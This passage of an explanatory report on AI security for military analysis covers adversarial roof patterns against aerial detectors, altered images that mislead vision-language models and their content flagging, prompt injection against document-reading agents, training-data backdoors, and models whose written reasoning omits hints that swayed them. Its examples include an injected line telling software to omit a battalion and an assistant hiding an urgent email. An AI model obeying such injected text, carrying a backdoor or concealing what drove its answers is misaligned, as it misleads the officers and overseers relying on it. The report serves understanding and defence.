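In the street, roof sheets worked about as well outdoors as in the digital test. Strips worked better than roof sheets in the digital test but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that strips need an exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors, shadows and changes of angle disrupt their effect, whereas a roof sheet moves with the vehicle. In the car park, the score fell by 79% for a blue car in shade and by 25% for a white car in sunlight. Three cars are too few to tell whether colour, light or something else made the difference.

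Several conditions favoured the attackers. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and Du and colleagues designed the patterns with complete knowledge of the detector, including its weights. An enemy would rarely have that knowledge, although an army that adapts a public model gives its enemy a good substitute to practise on. The cameras were also very low. A roof sheet would cover 1/2,500 as many pixels if the same camera were at 3,000 metres instead of 60, and the pattern would probably blur into one colour. A longer lens would restore the detail, but the light would still pass through far more haze. None of the tests involved military vehicles or a military detector.

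Czaja and colleagues (2018) and den Hollander and colleagues (2020) had already designed patterns to deceive aerial classifiers and detectors, but Du and colleagues point out that they tested them only digitally. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that patterns placed around targets, without covering them, had strong effects on several aerial detectors. Complete knowledge of the enemy's software therefore seems less essential than the 2021 experiment suggests.

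### Altered images and vision-language models

Vision-language models are easy to mislead, even though they learn from far more images than a vehicle detector does and can reason about what a picture shows. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The researchers altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe each as a different picture of their choosing. No colour value changed by more than 16 of 255 levels. They designed the alterations on three freely available image models, without using the commercial ones.

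The researchers had each commercial model describe both the altered photograph and the chosen picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. The success rate averaged 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. The best earlier method averaged 65.5% on the same models. Fainter changes succeeded less often. On six of the ten models, halving the limit on changes to 8 levels cut the success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%.

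The altered images also lowered six commercial models' average accuracy on specific questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%. In another test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to flag violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. The share they flagged fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude.

More reasoning was not a reliable defence. The attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70% when Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high. Reasoning can expose a contradiction within a picture, but if the model's early processing has already misread a road as a market, the later steps have little other information to use.

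The experiment is a limited guide to military use. A similarity rating of 0.5 is a loose standard, and some successes may be descriptions that only partly match the chosen picture. Developers have since released newer models. Most importantly, the researchers tested digital files, so the results don't show that paint on a roof could mislead these models in aerial images. An enemy is more likely to exploit the weakness by posting altered pictures online, where analysts collect them and may ask a vision-language model to sort or describe them. Even then, a website that compresses or resizes the pictures might weaken the effect.

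### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ 8/255 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the change to each pixel value and L the size of the model's error. For every image, the developers first search for the small change that makes the current model's error as large as possible. They then adjust the weights to reduce the error on that altered image, and repeat both steps throughout training. The search is expensive. In a common version it makes each round of training nine times as costly, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

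Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as horse, ship and truck. Bartoldson and colleagues set a record in 2024 with a model that correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. It had trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic.

They also estimated how far the method could go. They trained many models of different sizes and fitted their errors to the formula

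L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. The formula predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. To get there, developers would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Such forecasts assume that the training method stays the same, so a better method could make them obsolete.

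The record has barely improved since. The top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same attacks, correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of ordinary ones, according to *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison by Bunzel. This doesn't prove that the method has reached its limit, because none of the 98 models in that category of the leaderboard is more recent than 2024, and researchers may have moved on to other problems.

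Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found that the robust models were usually, but not always, less accurate on unaltered images. On average, they lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. In two of the four groups of models, the robust model that did best against its ordinary counterpart was 0.4 points more accurate.

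Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often the enemy attacks and which images it attacks. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. If it gets every attacked image wrong, as CLIP did, the leaderboard's top robust model gives more correct answers overall once attacks exceed about 7% of images. But overall accuracy is the wrong measure in war because the enemy chooses which images to attack. If 1% of the vehicles are launchers and all of them have an adversarial pattern on the roof, then at the same accuracy rates the ordinary model scores 98.5% overall and the robust one 93.4%, but the ordinary model finds no launchers.

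Newer defences sacrifice less accuracy on unaltered images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of each image and partly replaced the output of one early component of CLIP with a fixed pattern, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Across 16 image collections, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 57.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 69.8% to 67.0%. An earlier method that retrained the model on 1.28 million images reached 52.8% under attack and 56.2% on unaltered images. The new defence reduced accuracy more on satellite pictures, from 54.8% to 46.2% on unaltered images in the EuroSAT collection. Recognising small objects from above may depend more than most tasks on the detail that the filter removes.

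All these percentages apply to faint changes spread over the whole image. A printed sheet on a vehicle's roof makes a large change to a small area, which training only against faint changes does not cover. Woo and Lee recommend adding realistic patches to the training images, both on vehicles and around them. Developers would still have to guess which patterns an enemy will try.

### A guarantee and its size

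Adversarial training offers no proof that a cleverer attack won't succeed. Certified robustness does offer a proof, though only for changes below a stated size. In the best-known method, randomised smoothing, software makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the label with the most votes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

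R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winning label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so few votes can change. The larger the winning label's lead, the larger the shift it can withstand.

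Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "launcher" wins by 99% to 1%. Then

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58

If the vote is 80% to 20%, R is only 0.21. Even a radius of 0.58 is very small for a whole image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and a change of 0.58 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half a brightness level. A printed patch that changes 10,000 of the values by 0.5 each has a size of 50, about 86 times the guaranteed radius of 0.58. Stronger noise gives a larger radius, but it soon hides a vehicle only a few pixels wide.

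The guarantee also does not mean that the label is right. If a classifier labels a timber lorry as a launcher with high confidence, the same formula certifies the wrong label. Software can only estimate the vote shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of failing. Thousands of classifications per image are also a heavy load for a drone's computer.

### More than one sensor

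A printed pattern changes how a vehicle looks to an ordinary camera but barely changes its engine heat or radar reflection. Combining sensors is therefore an obvious defence, but how well it works depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera and a heat sensor each find 95% of launchers and wrongly flag 2% of other vehicles, with independent errors, and that a roof pattern cuts the camera's detection rate to 20%.

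| Rule | Launchers found, no pattern | Launchers found, with pattern | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a vehicle if either sensor does | 99.8% | 96% | 4% |
| Flag a vehicle only if both do | 90% | 19% | 0.04% |

In the earlier example of rare targets, requiring both sensors to agree made alarms more trustworthy. Against a deliberate attack, that rule is the worse choice because the enemy can hide a launcher by defeating either sensor. Accepting an alarm from either sensor means the enemy must defeat both, but it doubles the false alarms. An army could instead have an analyst check every disagreement, but with 100,000 vehicles that would mean about 4,000 checks.

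A single camera can also provide some extra evidence over time. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections stay consistent between video frames, since a pattern may suppress a vehicle's score in some frames but not others. They also suggest searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns. Both checks are worth testing, but they are software too, and an enemy who knows about them can design a pattern to evade them.

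### What human vision shows

People recognise most of the altered pictures that mislead classifiers, which suggests that the weakness belongs to current models and not to vision in general. In a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. On average they got about 64% right, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formula predicted for models.

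The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because people could no longer see the labelled object with any confidence. In 39% of these images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's score rose to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. Part of the model's apparent failure is therefore a limit in principle, since no observer should be expected to identify an object that the attack has removed. The remaining gap of 17 points looks like a limit of the method.

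The comparison favors people, however, because the attacks targeted the model. Nobody can calculate which faint change would most mislead a particular person's visual system, so nobody knows how people would do under an equally direct attack. In earlier studies that Bartoldson and colleagues review, images designed against ordinary networks misled people only when they had limited time to look, but images designed against robust networks could mislead them even with extra time. As networks become more robust, the alterations that still fool them seem to become more visible to people and more likely to mislead them.

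Human vision shows that a system can be much harder to deceive than today's classifiers. It does not show that any system can be impossible to deceive, or that training on labelled pictures will produce a system as robust as a person. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow even though the dataset has tiny images and only ten categories, which is a reason to doubt that such training will match human robustness soon.

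### Camouflage, decoys and printed patterns

Adversarial patterns work differently from the camouflage and decoys that armies have long used to deceive observers. Ordinary camouflage removes information. A net hides the outline of a launcher, so neither a person nor a model can recover it from the image. A decoy adds false information. An inflatable tank has a tank's shape and colour, so an observer can reasonably call it a tank. An adversarial pattern leaves the vehicle in plain view, and a person still sees a car with a strange poster on its roof, but the pattern exploits a flaw in how one model, or a family of similar models, interprets the image.

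This makes such patterns weak against an alert analyst, and possibly counterproductive, because the poster attracts attention. They are useful mainly where software screens the images first and people see only what it flags. If the software fails to flag a launcher, the analyst may never open that part of the image.

A pattern can also be easier to test and copy than traditional camouflage. An army that hides its vehicles under nets can't be sure what each enemy analyst will notice. With a copy of the enemy's detector, or a close substitute, it can test thousands of patterns in private and print the best one for every vehicle it owns. If the enemy uses the same detector on all its drones, the pattern may work against all of them. The enemy can reduce this risk by running several detectors of different designs, but the results on transfer between models suggest that some risk will remain.

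A printed pattern can stop working when the enemy retrains its model, because it depends on details of the weights, which every retraining changes. A net still hides a launcher after such an update. During the invasion of Ukraine, US forces had suppliers retrain detection models overnight, and a similar update could include photographs of a newly discovered pattern. The army under observation can then design another pattern if it can find out whether the old one has stopped working and can get a copy of the new model or a good enough substitute.

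## Hidden instructions and poisoned training data

An opponent can also manipulate a language model using only text, either by hiding an instruction in a document the model reads (prompt injection) or by planting material in its training data, which changes the model itself (data poisoning). Neither attack requires access to the army's computers.

### One stream of text

When an officer asks a chat tool to summarise a report, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the report into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The model then calculates a likely continuation. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to take account of them, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has no separate channel for instructions. If a sentence in the report looks enough like a request, the model may carry it out.

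Databases once had a similar weakness. Many websites took whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a surname, and pasted it into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. A visitor who typed SQL instead could make the database run it. In the 2010s this weakness led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The fix was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's entry separately. The command's structure is already fixed when the blank is filled, so the database can only treat the entry as a value.

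In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the cure for SQL injection. Programmers can keep a database's instructions separate from its data, but a language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, markers and special training all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

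He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that attacks will sometimes work, limit the harm they can do, and not use a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

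The argument is a reason why nobody can guarantee that a language model will keep its instructions separate from the other text it reads, but it isn't evidence of how often a well-trained model will confuse them. A clerk also reads orders and captured letters in the same language, but doesn't burn the files after finding "burn all files" in an enemy letter. This suggests that the limit comes from the method and isn't unavoidable in principle. Better training might make failures rare even if it can't rule them out.

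### A tool that reads the enemy's documents

Security researchers usually trust only the developer's instructions and, with some reservations, the user's input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the untrusted sources: web pages, files, emails, retrieved documents, the output of other AI tools and the model's stored notes. An intelligence staff can't assume, as a company can, that most of its documents are harmless, because the enemy wrote much of what the staff needs to read.

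Suppose a brigade has a tool that reads captured files and public posts each night and lists the enemy units near a valley. The enemy expects this and publishes a post containing a line that tells any software reading it to leave out a rocket battalion. If the attack works, the list omits the battalion but still looks complete, and the officer has no false statement to check.

The possible harm is greater if the tool is an agent, a language model that can act through other software, for example by searching files or sending messages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. An injected line might then make the agent leak private data as well as leave information out.

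An injected instruction is different from an ordinary lie, such as the false radio message about the bridge in the earlier example. The defences below are meant to stop an AI system from following instructions hidden in documents, and even a perfect one would not protect against such a lie.

### How often attacks succeed

The security firm Gray Swan measured this in a public competition it ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a successful attack made the assistant mark a message about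 a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

Of all the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

The rules helped the attackers, who saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. An enemy would know less about an army's tool, but could practise on the public versions of the commercial models that the Pentagon's chat portal relies on.

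A per-attempt success rate also understates the risk from an opponent who keeps trying. The table gives results for Anthropic's models, as reported in VentureBeat and two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
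| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen and mouse, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same task, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | not given | 2.0% after 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in 10 attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts was only 63%, so nearly all attempts must have failed on some tasks. The two results for Opus 4.6 show that a model can be safe in one setting and easy to deceive in another, so a buyer needs figures for the setting in which the army will use the model.

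The tests differ too much to compare every row, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested the same way, and the rate fell by more than half from the first to the second. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. In September 2026 Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks from earlier competitions. But contestants had often tailored those attacks to the models they faced, so a newer model has an advantage. A serious opponent would design new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Developers still pay outsiders to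 look for such attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists a public prompt-injection bounty among the pre-release checks.

### Ranking, marking and detecting

One defence is to train a model to put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and those in documents last. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, finds that this reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers mostly tested it on models answering questions, not on deployed agents. Another defence, called spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from a request. The review concludes that the evidence for all such defences shows "partial risk reduction, not a general solution".

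A separate detector can also look for injected instructions before the model reads a document. The NCSC post warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Detectors that learn from examples can instead flag harmless text. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a collection of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, which researchers use to measure these false alarms. False alarms could be a particular problem for an army, because captured military papers are full of real orders. A detector might flag "Ignore the previous route and proceed to the bridge" as an attack, although it may be an order that an analyst needs to see.

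Anthropic combines a check on incoming text with a second check that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. The second check adds much less protection if the same input defeats both, as is also true of two classifiers that examine the same vehicle.

### Designs that contain a deceived model

Other researchers accept that an attack may deceive the model and design the surrounding software to limit the consequences. In CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the part of the system that plans actions never sees untrusted text. For example, an officer might ask a tool to read today's captured documents, list the units they mention and save the list in the brigade's folder.

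A planning model reads only this request and writes a short program with those three steps. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the documents and returns the names. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules, such as a ban on sending anything from a classified file to an outside address. An injected line can still corrupt the list, but it can't add a fourth step, because the program was complete before any model read the documents.

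*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal test of whether such a design keeps secrets. The test compares the agent with a reference agent and checks whether an injection lets an attacker tell apart two versions of the user's data that the task alone would not distinguish. For example, if an agent's normal job is to order fuel for a convoy, the supplier can work out roughly how far the convoy will travel, but that leak comes with the task. If an injected line also lets the supplier tell the northern route from the southern one, the agent is insecure.

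These designs make a tool less flexible. With a fixed plan, the tool can't follow up a lead it finds in a document, such as the name of a second depot. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that isolating untrusted texts from one another also makes it harder to combine information from several sources, which is much of an analyst's work. The guarantee also covers only actions, so in the example the enemy can still get its battalion left off the list.

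In tests with a strong model, CaMeL caused a moderate loss of usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, against 84% for an undefended system. Small models do much worse. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion weights, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases. Three other defences rely on the agent's own model to write the security rules, and those rules let attacks through on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models.

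CapLite guarantees that injected text can't add an action that changes or sends something, and that no such action reaches a recipient or destination the user did not name, without requiring the model to write any rules. Under attack, agents completed 29.0% of tasks with CapLite and 27.2% with CaMeL, and CapLite processed only 18% as much text as CaMeL. The defences are not the only cause of these low scores, since small models also fail many tasks when nobody attacks them. Still, the scores suggest that a model small enough to run in a vehicle is a poor choice for an agent that reads enemy documents.

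Narrow permissions are simpler. The NCSC post recommends a rule, taken from a public discussion among developers, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the rule is applied strictly, a tool that has opened a captured letter should have no more access to the brigade's systems than the letter's author would. It could write a draft for an analyst but not search classified files or send messages. The Record reports that the rule's author said it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". That is a real drawback for an army that bought agents to save staff time, but the army can change permissions now, unlike the weakness in the model.

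### How poisoned data escapes ordinary tests

Data poisoning happens much earlier, when developers collect training material. An attacker who wants to stay hidden plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise works normally, and the behaviour may first appear months or years after the attacker planted the poisoned documents.

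A buyer therefore learns almost nothing about backdoors from an accuracy test. If none of 10,000 test questions contains the trigger, a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Searching the weights for a backdoor is also difficult because they are so hard to interpret. Image classifiers can likewise pass a test on clean pictures and fail when a mark chosen by the attacker appears.

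Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents for the larger models they tested as for the smaller ones. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

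The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how random the output was, by more than 200. An increase of 50 already indicates noticeably garbled text.

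One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. Clean text that never contains the trigger phrase also does little to weaken a model's learned response to it.

The same pattern appeared in the later training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one. This matters to an army that adapts a commercial model with its own data, because outside contractors often collect such data, and the researchers note that an opponent could infiltrate those contractors.

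### What the poisoning study leaves open

The study covers models of up to 13 billion weights, and leading commercial models are probably far larger. The behaviour it planted, producing gibberish, is also simple. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant, and that nobody yet knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for them. Making a model omit one battalion from an otherwise sensible summary would be more complex than making it produce gibberish.

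The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a chat tool. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Earlier studies by other teams reached no clear conclusion about whether such backdoors survive.

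Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. It says an attacker's main difficulty was always getting chosen text into the training data, not producing enough of it. This may be less difficult than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training collection. That is some 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model.

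An army that buys a closed model also can't inspect the training data itself, so it has to rely on the developer for the check that gives the defender its advantage.

### Checking where data came from

Developers can record each document's source and collection date, and give less weight to sites that anyone can edit. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since a known office signed it. Neither the record nor the signature shows that the original content was sound. Filtering out suspicious documents also helps, but searching for the trigger prompt would not catch every attack. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned a planted response to a prompt that appeared nowhere in its training data.

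These checks are most practical for the material an army adds itself, because the army controls who collects it and can keep every version. If staff later find a backdoor, they can trace the documents that caused it, remove them and retrain the model.

Records of origin also help against prompt injection. A captured letter is not trustworthy, but its origin is known, so software can label it as enemy text and withdraw permissions from a model whenever the model reads it. The label has to stay with the text. If one tool summarises the letter and another reads the summary, the summary must also be labelled as containing some of the enemy's words.

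### Battlefield evidence

There is little public evidence of how such attacks work against fielded military systems. *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), an article from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. DARPA's description of its SABER programme lists data poisoning among the attacks that nobody had practically demonstrated in operational settings. The agency concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said there was no well-developed way to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses.

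DARPA's SABER program is meant to build a team that attacks military AI to find its weaknesses. It covers air and ground systems that armed forces could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the test systems as a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The attackers will receive different amounts of information about these systems, which should show how much safer a system is when an enemy knows little about it.

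Neither test system is a language model that reads documents, so the best figures for an analyst's tool still come from civilian tests. The lack of known attacks on such tools is weak evidence that they are safe, because a well-concealed injection produces a summary that looks ordinary, and an army that discovered one would have good reasons to keep it secret.

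## Why a model's reasons are hard to read

A backdoor can stay hidden in a model because nobody can read its weights the way a programmer reads code. Ordinary outputs are hard to explain for the same reason. When a classifier labels a timber lorry as a launcher, someone with full access to the model can record every step of the calculation and still not find a reason that an officer could check.

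### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people call a system a "black box". The maker or the army may keep its workings secret, the users may lack the training to understand it, or the calculation may be too complex for anyone, even the developers, to follow.

Israel's Lavender is opaque to the public mainly because it is secret. Outsiders don't know how many points a change of address adds to a person's risk score, though the people who built the system may. A staff officer who reads "tank, 84%" as a promise that the model will be right 84 times in 100 lacks training. Secrecy and lack of training are limits of practice, which an army can reduce by showing the system to a cleared inspector or giving its staff a short course. Only complexity is a technical problem. Even a developer with full access and an expert team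 usually can't explain why one image scored 0.91 and a similar one 0.40.

Secrecy also makes complex models harder to understand. Most tools for looking inside a model need its weights or internal values, which sellers of closed models withhold. Commercial developers often show users only a summary of a model's written reasoning.

### Highlighting the pixels that mattered

For image classifiers, the most common explanation is a heat map laid over the image. In one version, software covers each small square of the image in turn with grey, runs the classifier again and colours the square by how far the score falls. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.91 for "launcher". Covering the tubes lowers the score to 0.89, while covering the bare ground beside the vehicle lowers it to 0.35. The classifier apparently relies on the ground. A faster version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel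 were slightly brighter, which takes one backward pass through the network instead of thousands of runs.

Either method can mislead. Suppose a classifier reports a launcher whenever it detects tubes or stabilising legs. If both are in view, covering only one does not change the result, so the map wrongly indicates that neither mattered.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layers nearest the output. A map that explains the network's decisions should then change completely. Simple brightness maps did change, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects,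 but edge-detection software, which has no training, produces similar pictures.

Passing this test is only a minimum, because a heat map shows where a classifier's evidence lies but not what that evidence is. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave an example in 2019 of a picture whose heat map for "husky" looked almost the same as its heat map for "flute". Likewise, a bright patch over a vehicle's rear deck could mean that the classifier recognised launch tubes or that it mistook logs for them. An enemy can also manipulate the heat map. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2017 that faint changes to a picture can move the highlighted area without changing the label.

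A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it can be used to predict a mistake. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI and Google mapped the internal activity of an image classifier and noticed that it seemed to tell woks from frying pans partly by the food around them, treating noodles as evidence for a wok. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a picture then fooled the classifier 45% of the time, so the explanation had identified a cue that affected the output. An army that finds such a cue can remove it by training the model on new pictures, but an enemy could find it first and use it as a disguise.

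### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a heat map, these steps give an officer an apparent reason in words, though they may leave out some of what influenced the answer. The steps themselves can influence the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written to generate the rest.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning cites the hint as a factor. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 and found that the reasoning cited the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

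*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and a language model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference to the rate, and the kind of hint mattered more.

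| What the hint said | Switches to the hinted answer | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

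These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young used blunter hints and a looser definition of acknowledgment. A second scoring method, which counted certain key phrases as an admission, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. The difference suggests that the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. In a headquarters, a model could similarly mention a colonel's view, appear to weigh the evidence independently, and then agree with the colonel.

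When a model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the hint may not always have caused the switch. The study asked each question only once without a hint, so it can't show how often an answer would have changed anyway. If 3% of answers had moved to the hinted option by chance, that would account for about 180 of the 650 switches in the table's first row. Chance would matter much less in the last row.

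Users often see only the final answer, where admissions are rarer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in an answer. Young interprets the gap as suppression. But a reply to a multiple-choice question can be very short, which leaves little room for an admission, and nobody has run the same test on staff summaries.

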